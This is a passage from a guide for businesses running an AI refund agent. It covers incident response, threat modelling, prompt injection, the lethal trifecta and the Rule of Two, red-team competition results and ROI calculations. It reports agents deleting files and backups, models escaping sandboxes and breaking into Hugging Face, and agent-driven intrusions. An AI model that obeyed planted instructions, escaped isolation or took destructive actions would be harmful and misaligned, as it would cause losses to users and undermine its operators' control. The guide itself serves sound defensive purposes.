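The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens but admits it hadn't made it obvious which one to choose. Its website delayed deletions for 48 hours so users could undo them, but deletions sent directly by a program took effect at once. According to ITPro, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the same command had also deleted the backups. Railway recovered the data from separate copies it keeps elsewhere in case of disaster, and it now applies the 48-hour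 delay to deletions sent by programs too.

As the host, Railway has an interest in blaming the agent, so its admissions about its own product are the more convincing part of its account. They also show that a narrower token would have prevented the deletion, and that a delay would have reduced it from an outage to an inconvenience. Nobody could have read the command, understood it and pressed a stop button in nine seconds.

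Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too. In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes when asked to renumber pages. The professor recovered them because Dropbox kept old versions outside the agent's reach (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). Another agent reportedly wiped a TV show's finished season from a production server, but this time the show was left unable to air (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

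### How to stop an agent and repair the damage

Suppose a courier redesigns its tracking page, and the refund agent starts to read "label printed" as "returned". By evening it has paid 60 refunds averaging $45, or $2,700, for goods that nobody has sent back. An alert for refunds without returns goes off, and the retailer takes five steps:

1. **Pause.** Staff stop the agent from taking new requests and switch off its payment tool. They check any request that was halfway through, since a customer may have received the money but no email, or the reverse.
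2. **Revoke its credentials.** Another copy of the agent or a scheduled job may still be running, so the payment system should also refuse the agent's account. Otherwise a token that the agent already holds may keep working until it expires. Staff should suspend the account without deleting it, because they need its records.
3. **Reverse what it did.** Staff use the traces to list every refund that relied on the misread page. They cancel payments that haven't gone through and ask customers to return the rest. If the retailer recovers a fifth of the money, it loses $2,160.
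4. **Tell those affected.** Customers need a plain explanation before anyone asks them for money, and the staff who answer the phones need it first. If the agent exposed personal data, the GDPR generally gives the retailer 72 hours from discovery to notify the authority.
5. **Find the cause.** The retailer corrects how the agent reads the tracking page, adds the case to its tests and restarts the agent on 5% of requests.

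The agent shouldn't do the repairs itself. Abdelwahab observes that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. The same misreading that caused the wrong refunds would also cause errors in the agent's list of refunds to reverse.

When the agent is paused, staff have to take over about 233 requests a day, which is 47 hours of work and takes six people. A retailer that has cut its refund team to the two or three people needed for the requests the agent passes on can't find six more the same day. Its managers will be tempted to leave a faulty agent running, so the retailer should prepare a way to slow the agent down that needs fewer staff. For example, the agent could continue to propose decisions while one employee approves the payments, which takes two minutes each. Approval works better than usual here because the employee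 knows which mistake to look for.

The retailer should practise all this on a quiet morning, before it needs to, and time how long it takes. Learning to reverse 60 refunds takes much longer than learning to press a stop button. In EY's survey, most organisations could halt an agent at once, but few had the full chain of control that includes recovery.

### Why companies with better controls report more rollbacks

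Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that 74% of companies that had deployed an AI agent for customer communications had shut one down or rolled one back. The share was 81% among those that described their safeguards as fully mature.

The survey asked whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". Of the companies with agents in production, 74% said yes. A company could answer yes after withdrawing a single agent, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of agents fail. Only 62% of the companies surveyed had agents in production, so about 46% of all respondents had withdrawn at least one. About 31% of respondents gave leaked data as the reason, 21% gave false statements or risk to the brand, and 17% said that they couldn't audit the agent's actions.

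Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* reports on a survey of 2,527 directors, vice-presidents and top executives in ten countries, conducted by an independent firm in January 2026. Sinch sells communications infrastructure, and it says on the document's cover that readers' communications infrastructure is the problem.

Sinch explains the 81% by saying that companies with mature safeguards notice failures that others miss. This is plausible, because a company that never checks its agents will report no rollbacks. Suppose 90% of companies in each group have an agent that fails badly enough to withdraw. If those with mature safeguards notice 90% of these failures and the others notice 80%, then 81% of the first group and 72% of the second will report a rollback, even though their agents fail equally often.

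But the number of agents could explain the gap just as well. Companies with mature safeguards may well run more agents. If each agent has a 30% chance of being withdrawn, a company with four agents has a 76% chance of at least one rollback, and one with five has an 83% chance. Some companies may also have built their safeguards because they had to roll back an earlier agent.

Sinch could test its explanation by asking how long each failure lasted and what it cost. If better detection is the reason, companies with mature safeguards should have found their failures sooner and lost less on each one. For its own agent, the retailer can record when each fault began, when someone noticed it, when the agent stopped, and how much money was recovered. If rollbacks increase while the time to notice and the loss per fault fall, the retailer's supervision is probably improving.

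## Protecting an agent from attack

The refund agent's error rate on honest requests is a poor guide to how it will perform under attack, because an attacker can repeat whatever works. The retailer therefore has to work out separately who might attack the agent and how.

### A threat model for the refund agent

A threat model describes how someone could deliberately misuse a system. The agent's owner can draw one up in an afternoon with a developer and a person who deals with fraud:

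1. List what is worth stealing or changing, including information.
2. Find every place where outside material reaches the agent.
3. List everything the agent's tools allow it to do, ignoring the instructions it is supposed to follow.
4. Write down who would attack and what they would gain.
5. Combine these into likely attacks. Start with the ones that would cost the most and the ones an attacker could repeat.

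The second step often reveals text from unexpected sources. The refund agent makes five lookups per request, and the owner should ask who can write the text that each one returns. The customer writes the email and the delivery instructions in the account, the order may include a gift message, and the delivery record comes from the courier. Only the refund policy comes entirely from the retailer's staff, so the other four lookups can return text written by outsiders.

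| Worth stealing or changing | Who would want it | How they get in | What could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund money | Dishonest customers, organised fraudsters | Emails, photos, gift messages | The agent pays refunds the retailer doesn't owe |
| Customers' addresses and orders | Data thieves, or someone looking for a former partner | Emails that pretend to come from another customer | The agent looks up the wrong person and sends out their details |
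| The agent's credentials | Intruders | A tool the retailer bought, or the tool's supplier | The intruder uses the payment system directly |
| The refund policy | A dishonest employee | The folder where staff keep the policy | The agent applies a false rule to every request |

Dishonest customers are the most likely attackers, but the $100 limit keeps what they can gain from each attack small. An attack that steals customers' addresses is less likely but much worse, because the retailer can't take back an address once the agent has sent it.

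A small retailer can't count on being too unimportant to attack, because an attacker whose software does most of the work can try one more company with almost no extra effort. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, mentions a hacker who reportedly used AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites over several weeks and broke into more than 100.

### Why models follow hidden instructions

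In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains why this works. The surrounding program joins the retailer's instructions, the customer's email and any lookup results into one sequence of tokens, and the model chooses what to write next based on the whole sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight, but nothing in the model makes it treat the email purely as data. Whether it follows a planted instruction is a matter of probability, so the same email may fail nine times and work the tenth.

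Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Language models have no equally reliable defense because their instructions and data are both ordinary language.

The refund agent is harder to protect than an agent that only summarises documents, because it can't ignore every instruction in an email. "Please refund my kettle" is an instruction, and the agent has to act on it while disregarding another one further down that is supposedly from the head of customer service.

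### Ten risks and the refund agent

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a list for agents in December 2025 that it says hundreds of experts helped shape (OWASP, 2025). The list is useful for checking a threat model, because an owner who has thought only about emails will find several risks that their model lacks. It doesn't measure how often each risk occurs.

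| OWASP category | What it could mean for the refund agent | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | An email gets the agent to work for its sender | Limit what the agent can do |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses its payment tool for a false claim | Check every payment against the order |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Someone uses the agent's access for their own ends | Narrow, short-lived credentials |
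| 4. Supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to the courier tool contains hostile code | Approve each version before use |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a program from an attachment | Provide no tool for running code |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | The agent saves a false note and believes it next month | Start each request afresh |
| 7. Insecure communication between agents | A forged message clears a suspicious customer | Verify who sent each message |
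| 8. Cascading failures | One false clearance leads to hundreds of refunds | Daily limits and a way to pause |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A reviewer believes the agent's confident explanation | Show the reviewer the order itself |
| 10. Rogue agents | The agent pursues something nobody asked for | Monitoring and a stop button |

One of these risks can lead to another. Straiker's *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI* describes a sequence in which an attacker hijacks an agent's goal, the agent misuses its tools, the damage spreads to other systems, and people miss it because they trust the agent's confident output. Straiker sells protection against such attacks, but the sequence is plausible, and an owner can stop it at any step.

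The list also introduces the principle of least agency. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains that an agent should have only as much autonomy as it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege. For example, an agent may need access to the payment system but not the freedom to decide how many payments to make.

An attacker can misuse an agent's credentials without stealing them. If an attacker's email tricks the agent into opening another customer's order, the order system receives a valid token from the real agent. Having tokens expire after ten minutes limits the damage from a stolen token but doesn't prevent this attack. To prevent it, the order system has to check that the order belongs to the customer who sent the email.

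**Tools.** A tool can be malicious from the start, or an attacker can take over a trusted one. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* gives the example of Amazon Q, a programming assistant with more than 950,000 installations, which an attacker compromised in 2025. Even a tool the agent never uses can be dangerous, because the model reads the tool's description when choosing what to do, and an attacker can plant instructions there. The retailer should keep each tool at an approved version and have someone read any change to its description as carefully as a change to its code.

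**Memory.** A prompt injection normally affects only the request that contains it. If the agent can save notes for later, the attack may continue to affect its work for months. A false note on one customer's account affects only that customer, but one in the agent's general guidance could affect all 7,000 requests the agent resolves each month. The refund agent doesn't need saved notes, because the facts it uses are already in the order and payment records. An agent that does need memory should store the source and date of each note, so that staff can delete everything that came from a bad source.

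**Other agents.** Suppose the refund agent asks another company's fraud agent to check a customer, and forwards the customer's email with the question. Any instructions planted in the email also reach the fraud agent. Verifying the fraud agent's identity stops forged answers, but the real fraud agent may have followed the planted instructions. A good rule is to trust another agent's message no more than the least trustworthy thing that agent has read. The refund agent can use the answer as evidence, but "customer cleared" should never raise the refund agent's payment limit.

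### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Since nobody can reliably stop a model from following planted instructions, Willison proposes limiting what a successful attack can achieve. An agent can leak information if it has what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Almost anything can provide the way out, including a web request, an image that loads from another site, or a link for the user to click.

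As evidence, Willison lists many affected products, including ChatGPT, Slack, GitHub Copilot Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Their makers fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But a company that combines tools from several suppliers may recreate the problem, and no single supplier can fix it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

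- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not act autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the company needs another reliable way to validate them. Meta's version is broader than Willison's because it covers changes the agent makes as well as data it leaks. For example, someone who wants an undeserved refund does not need to extract private data, so blocking the ways to send data out would not stop them.

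The rule makes agents much less useful. In Meta's examples, a travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details must ask before making any booking. A research assistant can visit any website but works in a closed environment without the user's accounts. An agent that writes code on a company's live systems may read only material from trusted authors. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit within the rule, such as background processes where approvals would be disruptive or ineffective. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, thinks people underestimate the restriction, since customers' emails and suppliers' documents count as untrusted.

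The refund agent has all three properties, and removing any one of them would be expensive.

| Property removed | How | What the retailer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Customers choose from fixed options on a form | The agent can't deal with anything that needs explaining, and a script could do the rest |
| Private data and sensitive systems | The agent can't open accounts or orders | It can only explain the policy, like a chatbot |
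| Changes and outside communication | Staff approve every payment and every email | Up to $14,000 a month, at $1 each, or a third of the staff savings |

A cheaper option is to split the work between two models. The first has no tools. It reads the email and fills in a form with the order number, one reason from a list of ten, and a choice of cash or store credit. A program rejects any other value. The second model never sees the email and uses only the form to look up the order and pay. An attacker who fools the first model can only submit a false form, which any dishonest customer could already do.

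This design works only if the second model's lookups also leave out gift messages and other text from outsiders. It also loses some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive. If 15% of the 7,000 requests don't fit the form and go to staff, the design costs $6,300 a month, compared with $2,100 at 5%.

The Rule of Two has gaps too. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can post publicly in the company's name can do harm even without access to private data, yet the rule allows it because it has only two of the properties. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's ordinary mistakes, and that approval does little if the user confirms without looking. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so approval is a weak substitute for removing a property.

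### What attack tests have found

In spring 2025, the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a public competition with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (3.4%) got an agent to break its rules. Every model failed in every kind of job at least once.

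Instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed to it directly. For forbidden actions, such as unauthorised purchases, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The rates for hidden instructions are much higher than the 3.4% success rate per attempt because a session could contain many attempts. Better models were not consistently safer, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

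All of those models are now old. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up competition with 13 newer models, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts. This time, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

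Participants could see the agent's conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks made in a single message. But successes kept rising in proportion to attempts, so the participants had not run out of ideas when the competition ended.

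A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. In a separate Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figure for 100 tries would have been over 99%, so some attacks evidently kept failing however often the testers repeated them.

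The newest of these tests had a much better result. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation company Trajectory Labs to attack programming agents in July 2026, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Successful attacks would have led to harm such as stolen data or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 running in Claude Code with its automated action check. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded with a similar check and 19.03% without it.

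| Test | Attempts | Models | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition, spring 2025 | About 1.8 million | 22 | 3.4% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, published March 2026 | About 272,000 | 13 | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| Trajectory Labs, July 2026 | 720 | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with a check | 0% |
| The same | 720 | GPT-5.6 Sol, with a check | 5.83% |

The zero seems to be mostly due to the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded even without the check. In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work. The check on its own missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

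Even with no successful attacks in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4% if the attempts were independent. But the attempts were ten runs each of only 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are much alike, so up to about 4% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable.

A bigger limitation is that the attacks did not adapt. Trajectory Labs had tuned them against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas participants in the competitions could see what failed and try something else. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have easily beaten other defences for which the reported attack success rate was 0%. The comparison with OpenAI also needs caution, because Anthropic paid for the test and OpenAI released a new version of its check shortly before Anthropic published the results. Both companies have since replaced the models.

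Willison (2026) hoped that Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. An outside researcher later reported a successful attack on Claude Code with the check turned on. Crosley concludes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that developers had been relying on the wrong layer of protection. That seems right, although the large drop from the 2025 results means current models are probably much harder to fool. The retailer still shouldn't give an agent access that would be disastrous if someone fooled it once.

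### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

Attackers may not need to fool the agent if they can get in through other software. On 26 October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software for sales, HR, IT and administration. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

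Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records. It denied that they had reached its source code, its model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic said Cathedral had earlier spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

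The companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it did, which would break the programme's rules. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so it benefits if people are alarmed, while Anthropic benefits if they are reassured.

Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Washington Post's request and considered the problems significant, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report. He considers the risk from connected third-party software common and difficult, but thinks Anthropic could have managed it better.

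Both sides agree that the agents got in through ordinary business software, which is what matters most to other companies. The retailer's threat model should therefore include the help-desk product, the courier's tool and anything else that connects to the systems the refund agent uses. The retailer should know what each one can read and how to disconnect it.

Anthropic's response is a fair model for this. Its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff cut off the access the same day. They also disabled the affected products until the suppliers confirmed a fix. A retailer that disabled its help-desk software would need another way to receive refund requests in the meantime.

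### Which defences hold when the model fails

The retailer should judge each defence by what it still prevents after an attacker has fooled the model. By that standard, limits outside the model are the most dependable protection.

| Defence | For the refund agent | What a fooled agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | It can open only the account of the customer who wrote in, and has no tool for changing bank details | Misuse that customer's data and orders |
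| Isolation | It runs apart from other systems, with no stored keys and no open internet | Misuse its own tools |
| Spending caps | $100 per order, $100 per customer over 30 days, $14,000 in total over 24 hours | Lose money up to the cap |
| Outbound restrictions | It writes only to the address on file, using templates without links | Send the customer a false or unsuitable template |
| Model-level resistance | A model that is hard to fool, with a filter and an automated check | Anything the other defences allow |

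**Access limits** come first because an agent can't leak records it has no access to. The order system has to identify the customer, since the model might accept whatever name an email gives. The sender's address is weak proof because people can fake it. Sending the reply to the address on file keeps the answer from someone impersonating a customer.

**Isolation** limits the damage to the agent's own tools only if it is complete. The Record describes tests in which Anthropic's models reached the internet through a path left open by mistake and treated the real systems they found there as part of the exercise. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape from a closed test environment, then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The refund agent has no tool for running code, so it is much less likely to do anything similar. The retailer should still check regularly, from inside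 the agent's environment, that the agent can't reach the internet.

Spending caps work especially well because refunds go only to the original card and can't exceed what the customer paid. To take $14,000 in a day, a fraudster would need at least 140 customer accounts and would first have to buy $14,000 worth of goods. The fraudster could then keep the goods and get the money back, but that takes much more work than writing one email.

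A similar cap can protect information. The agent handles about 333 requests a day, so the retailer could stop it from opening more than 500 accounts in 24 hours. If the access limit failed, a thief could take at most 500 customers' details before the agent stopped, rather than the whole database.

**Outbound restrictions** rank fourth mainly because the refund agent has to write to customers. A message template with a free-text field could leak anything the agent knows, so its fields should accept only dates, amounts and order numbers. An agent that never contacts outsiders can be blocked from sending any messages to them, and for that agent this defence would rank much higher.

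**Model-level resistance** comes last because the retailer is planning for the case where it has already failed. It is still worth having. If an attacker sends 500 emails and each success wins $100, the retailer loses $2,900 when 5.8% of the emails work and $200 when 0.4% work. But once an attacker has wording that works, the success rate may jump from 0.4% to nearly 100%, while the caps stay the same.

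Willison is deeply suspicious of products that promise to detect 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. Whether it is enough for an agent depends on what a successful attack could do. If the agent issues $100 refunds under a daily cap, stopping 95% of attacks would save most of the money, but if it can read customers' addresses, the 5% that get through could do nearly as much harm as if none were stopped. McKerchar observes in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that companies' agents often already have all three of the trifecta's properties. Owners of such agents should spend first on limits around private data and then on better detection.

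The retailer can test the outer defences without writing any attacks. It gives a trusted employee the same account and tools as the refund agent, in a copy of the live systems with invented customers, and asks the employee to do as much damage as possible in four hours. This costs $120 in wages. An attacker who completely fooled the model could steal anything the employee manages to steal, however good the model is. If the employee can send one customer's address to another, the retailer should fix the order system or the email tool before it spends anything on a new model.

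## Calculating the return on an agent

The limits, tests and reviews that make the refund agent safe enough to run also cost money, and its savings have to cover them. The owner can check this with three formulas:

*return on investment (ROI) = (benefits − costs) ÷ costs, over a stated period*

*payback = cost of building the agent ÷ net gain per month*

*cost per correct outcome = all running costs ÷ number of tasks finished correctly*

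ROI is the gain on each dollar spent, and payback is how long the retailer takes to recover its initial investment. Cost per correct outcome is most useful for comparing the agent with staff, or one model with another.

### The refund agent's accounts

| Refund agent, one month | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cost saved | 7,000 requests × $6 | $42,000 |
| Model and tools | 10,000 requests × $0.60 | $6,000 |
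| Reviews of the agent's work | 1,000 traces × $1.50 | $1,500 |
| Wrong refunds beyond those staff would make | 140 × $40 | $5,600 |
| Upkeep | Assumed | $12,000 |
| Total cost | | $25,100 |
| Net gain | $42,000 − $25,100 | $16,900 |
| ROI | $16,900 ÷ $25,100 | 67% |
| Cost per correct outcome | $25,100 ÷ 6,860 | $3.66 |
| Payback on a $150,000 build | $150,000 ÷ $16,900 | About 9 months |

The retailer pays for the model on all 10,000 requests, because the agent also reads the 3,000 it passes to staff. The average wrong refund is $45. The retailer recovers a fifth of that and spends $4 of staff time trying to recover the money, so each wrong refund costs it $40 on average.

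About $3,700 of the upkeep pays for controls described in earlier sections: the automated action check and the requests it blocks, approvals of refunds above $100, and reading traces after a change. Most of the rest pays for a developer's time.

A correct outcome from the agent costs $3.66, well below the $6 that staff cost per request. The true figure is slightly higher, because the 140 errors are only those beyond what staff would make. If staff would have got another 70 requests wrong, the agent's errors total 210, which leaves 6,790 correct outcomes at $3.70 each.

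If a cheaper model saved $3,000 a month but made 105 more errors, those errors would cost $4,200, and the cost per correct outcome would rise to $3.89. The retailer should keep the more expensive model, but comparing the two suppliers' prices would not show this.

The 67% leaves out the cost of building the agent. With the $150,000 included, the ROI depends heavily on the period:

| Period | Benefits | Costs | ROI |
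|---|---|---|---|
| One month, without the build | $42,000 | $25,100 | 67% |
| First year, with the build | $504,000 | $451,200 | 12% |
| Three years, with the build | $1,512,000 | $1,053,600 | 44% |

All three figures are correct and describe the same agent, so an ROI is nearly meaningless without its period and a list of the costs included. The three-year figure also depends on nothing changing in that time, which is unlikely when models and their prices change every few months.

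### How companies overstate the savings

**Counting closed cases as solved.** The agent closes a ticket when it has finished, but the customer may still need help and write again. If customers write again five percentage points more often after the agent's answers than after a staff member's, staff receive 350 more requests a month, which cost $2,100 to handle. A report that counts closed tickets might show these requests as 350 more successes.

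A return calculation can miss work that the agent has created or moved to other staff. The table includes the new work of reviewing, but other new work is harder to see. If staff spend two extra minutes on each of the 3,000 requests the agent passes on, reading what it has already done, those requests cost another $3,000. The savings may also appear in the customer service budget while the finance department does the checking, so nobody has the total even though each department's figures are right.

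**Choosing easy cases.** The $42,000 saving is based on an average of 12 minutes of staff time per request, but an agent usually resolves the simpler requests. If the 7,000 it resolves used to take staff 9 minutes each and the other 3,000 took 19, the average is still 12 minutes. But the agent saves only $4.50 per request, or $31,500 in total, and the net gain falls to $6,400.

The agent frees 1,400 hours a month, about nine full-time jobs, but this saves the retailer money only if it leaves vacancies open, cuts overtime, lets people go, or gives staff other work that it would otherwise have paid for. If the retailer uses only half of the time in these ways, the benefit is $21,000 a month, which is $4,100 less than the agent costs. The retailer breaks even when it uses about 60% of the time, or 837 hours a month.

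This may partly explain why, in McKinsey's *Four perspectives on what matters now in AI*, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's earnings.

The retailer also can't turn all the saved hours into cash and still keep enough people to take over when it has to pause the agent. Keeping two employees as cover, at 160 hours each, costs $9,600 a month, which would reduce the net gain to $7,300. The cost is lower if they do useful work while the agent is running.

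Testing the assumptions one at a time shows which matter most.

| Change | Net gain per month | Payback on the build |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16,900 | 9 months |
| The agent resolves 60% of requests, not 70% | $11,700 | 13 months |
| Twice as many wrong refunds | $11,300 | 13 months |
| Model and tools cost twice as much | $10,900 | 14 months |
| The resolved requests used to take 9 minutes, not 12 | $6,400 | 23 months |
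| The retailer uses half of the saved time | −$4,100 | Never |

The two largest changes concern the staff's time rather than the agent. Measuring how long staff took on simple requests is therefore a better use of an owner's time than spending weeks negotiating the price of the model.

Moderate problems can also combine. If the model costs twice as much and the resolved requests used to take 9 minutes each, the net gain is $400 a month and recovering the cost of the build takes 31 years.

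### Rare losses

The accounts don't include rare, large losses. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss, perhaps by exposing customers' records, which the $14,000 daily limit on refunds would not prevent. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, or about $1,667 a month. Including it reduces the net gain to $15,233 and the ROI to 57%.

In almost every year the retailer loses nothing, but in a bad year it loses nearly ten years of net gains at once. The average hides this by making the risk look like a modest monthly bill. If the retailer has only $1 million in reserve, a bad year bankrupts it, and it never earns the later gains that were supposed to balance the loss. The average is a fair guide for an insurer that covers thousands of retailers, because a few large claims a year won't ruin it.

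The owner should therefore ask separately whether the retailer could survive the worst loss the agent could cause. If not, the retailer should reduce the loss or insure against it, even if this costs more than $1,667 a month. An insurance premium of $2,500 would still leave a net gain of $14,400, provided the policy covers the agent's actions. It may be cheaper to narrow the agent's access, for example by letting it open only 500 accounts a day so that it can't expose a million at once.

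The 1% yearly chance of a disaster is also a guess. At 5%, the expected loss is $8,333 a month, about half of the net gain. The retailer can't confirm the guess from its own records, because it would need about 300 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 1%. Incidents at other companies are better evidence, though companies have good reason to keep them quiet.

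### Working out what the agent caused

Suppose 20% of customers used to write again about the same order within two weeks, and 18% do so after the agent starts work. The agent may have caused the drop, but a better courier or a quieter season could also explain it. To find out, the retailer needs to estimate what would have happened without the agent.

The retailer needs at least a baseline, so before launch it records the minutes staff spend on each type of request, their error rate and the share of customers who write again. It can't reliably reconstruct these figures later from memory. But comparing only before and after can mislead. If repeat contacts fell from 20% in December to 17% in February, and the year before they fell from 20% to 18% with no agent, at most one percentage point of the drop might be due to the agent. Companies also tend to buy an agent after a bad quarter, and the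 next quarter would probably have been better anyway.

**Random assignment** is the best method. The retailer sends a random share of customers to the agent and the rest to staff, as it already does when it releases the agent to 5% of cases. Seasons, couriers and advertising then affect both groups equally. The retailer has to compare everyone it sent to the agent, including those the agent passed to staff, with everyone it sent directly to staff. If it counts only the 70% of requests that the agent resolved, it compares easier requests with the usual mix.

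The groups must be large enough for the difference to stand out from chance. The usual standard is a 5% significance level, which means that if the agent makes no difference, the test wrongly finds one 5% of the time. With 80% power, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a fall from 20% to 18%:

*requests per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82) ÷ (0.20 − 0.18)² ≈ 6,000*

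The retailer receives 10,000 requests a month, so filling two groups of 6,000 takes about five weeks. If the agent gets only 5% of requests, or 500 a month, the test takes about six months. The agent's group then needs only 3,100 requests, because the comparison group is much larger. Detecting a fall of one point rather than two would take about 24,600 requests per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

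Keeping half of the requests with staff for five weeks costs the retailer about $17,000 in forgone gains. Studying repeat contacts alone would hardly justify that cost, since a two-point fall saves 200 contacts a month, or $1,200. But the test also measures staff time and wrong refunds, which determine whether the agent saves money at all.

Even a randomized test will understate an agent's benefit if the agent shortens the queue for everyone, because staff in the comparison group will also answer faster.

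**Staggered release** suits a company that can't easily split its customers. The retailer might start with kitchen goods and add electronics two months later. Suppose repeat contacts for kitchen goods fall from 20% to 17% after the launch, while those for electronics, still handled by staff, fall from 22% to 21%. The estimated effect is the difference between these changes, a fall of two percentage points. This assumes that both rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so the retailer should check that they moved together in the months before the launch. Choosing the first department at random also prevents a manager from starting with the easiest one.

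**Matched comparison** is the fallback when the agent is already running. For each request the agent resolved, the retailer finds one that staff handled with the same reason, a similar value and a customer with a similar history. But the agent passed requests to staff for reasons those fields may not record, such as an email from a confused or furious customer. The requests staff handled would then still be harder, and the agent would look better than it is. Requests from before the launch make better matches, although seasonal differences can again distort the comparison.

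### Why the cost of a model varies

The $6,000 for the model and tools is an average, and the cost of individual requests may vary widely. Providers charge for model use by the token, and at each step an agent usually sends the model everything that has happened so far. *TokenCast* (2026) explains that text from earlier steps therefore makes every later call more expensive.

If each step adds the same amount of text, the model reads one unit at the first step, two at the second and eight at the eighth, for a total of 36 over eight steps. Over 16 steps the total is 136, so an agent that takes twice as many steps reads almost four times as much. The kettle refund used 24,000 tokens in eight steps, and 16 similar steps would have used about 91,000.

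*TokenCast* cites research in which token use varied up to 30-fold between runs of the same task, though that is an extreme. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), which examined programming agents, found that the most expensive runs of a problem generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In the expensive runs, agents tended to view and edit the same file repeatedly. The equivalent for the refund agent would be searching for the same order six times under different spellings.

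If just 5% of the refund agent's requests used ten times the normal amount, the bill would rise by 45%, from $6,000 to $8,700. The retailer can limit this by passing any request to staff after, say, 20 tool calls. By then the agent is probably no longer making progress, and paying $6 for a person to handle the request is cheaper than letting the agent continue.

Better instructions also reduce the bill. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested agents on the same programming tasks with more and less complete descriptions. Replacing a full specification with a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7% and the number of turns by 16.4%, with increases on every task. Token use rose more than turns, as expected from the arithmetic above. Customers won't write specifications, but the retailer can ask for an order number on its contact form, which might save the agent several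 searches.

McKinsey's *The cost of intelligence* recommends sending each task to the cheapest model that does it well enough and limiting retries and tool calls. It also suggests caching, where the supplier stores text the agent sends repeatedly and charges less for it. McKinsey says this can cut the cost of repeated input by up to about 90%. Caching should suit the refund agent, because its instructions are the same for every request.

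### What the surveys of AI budgets found

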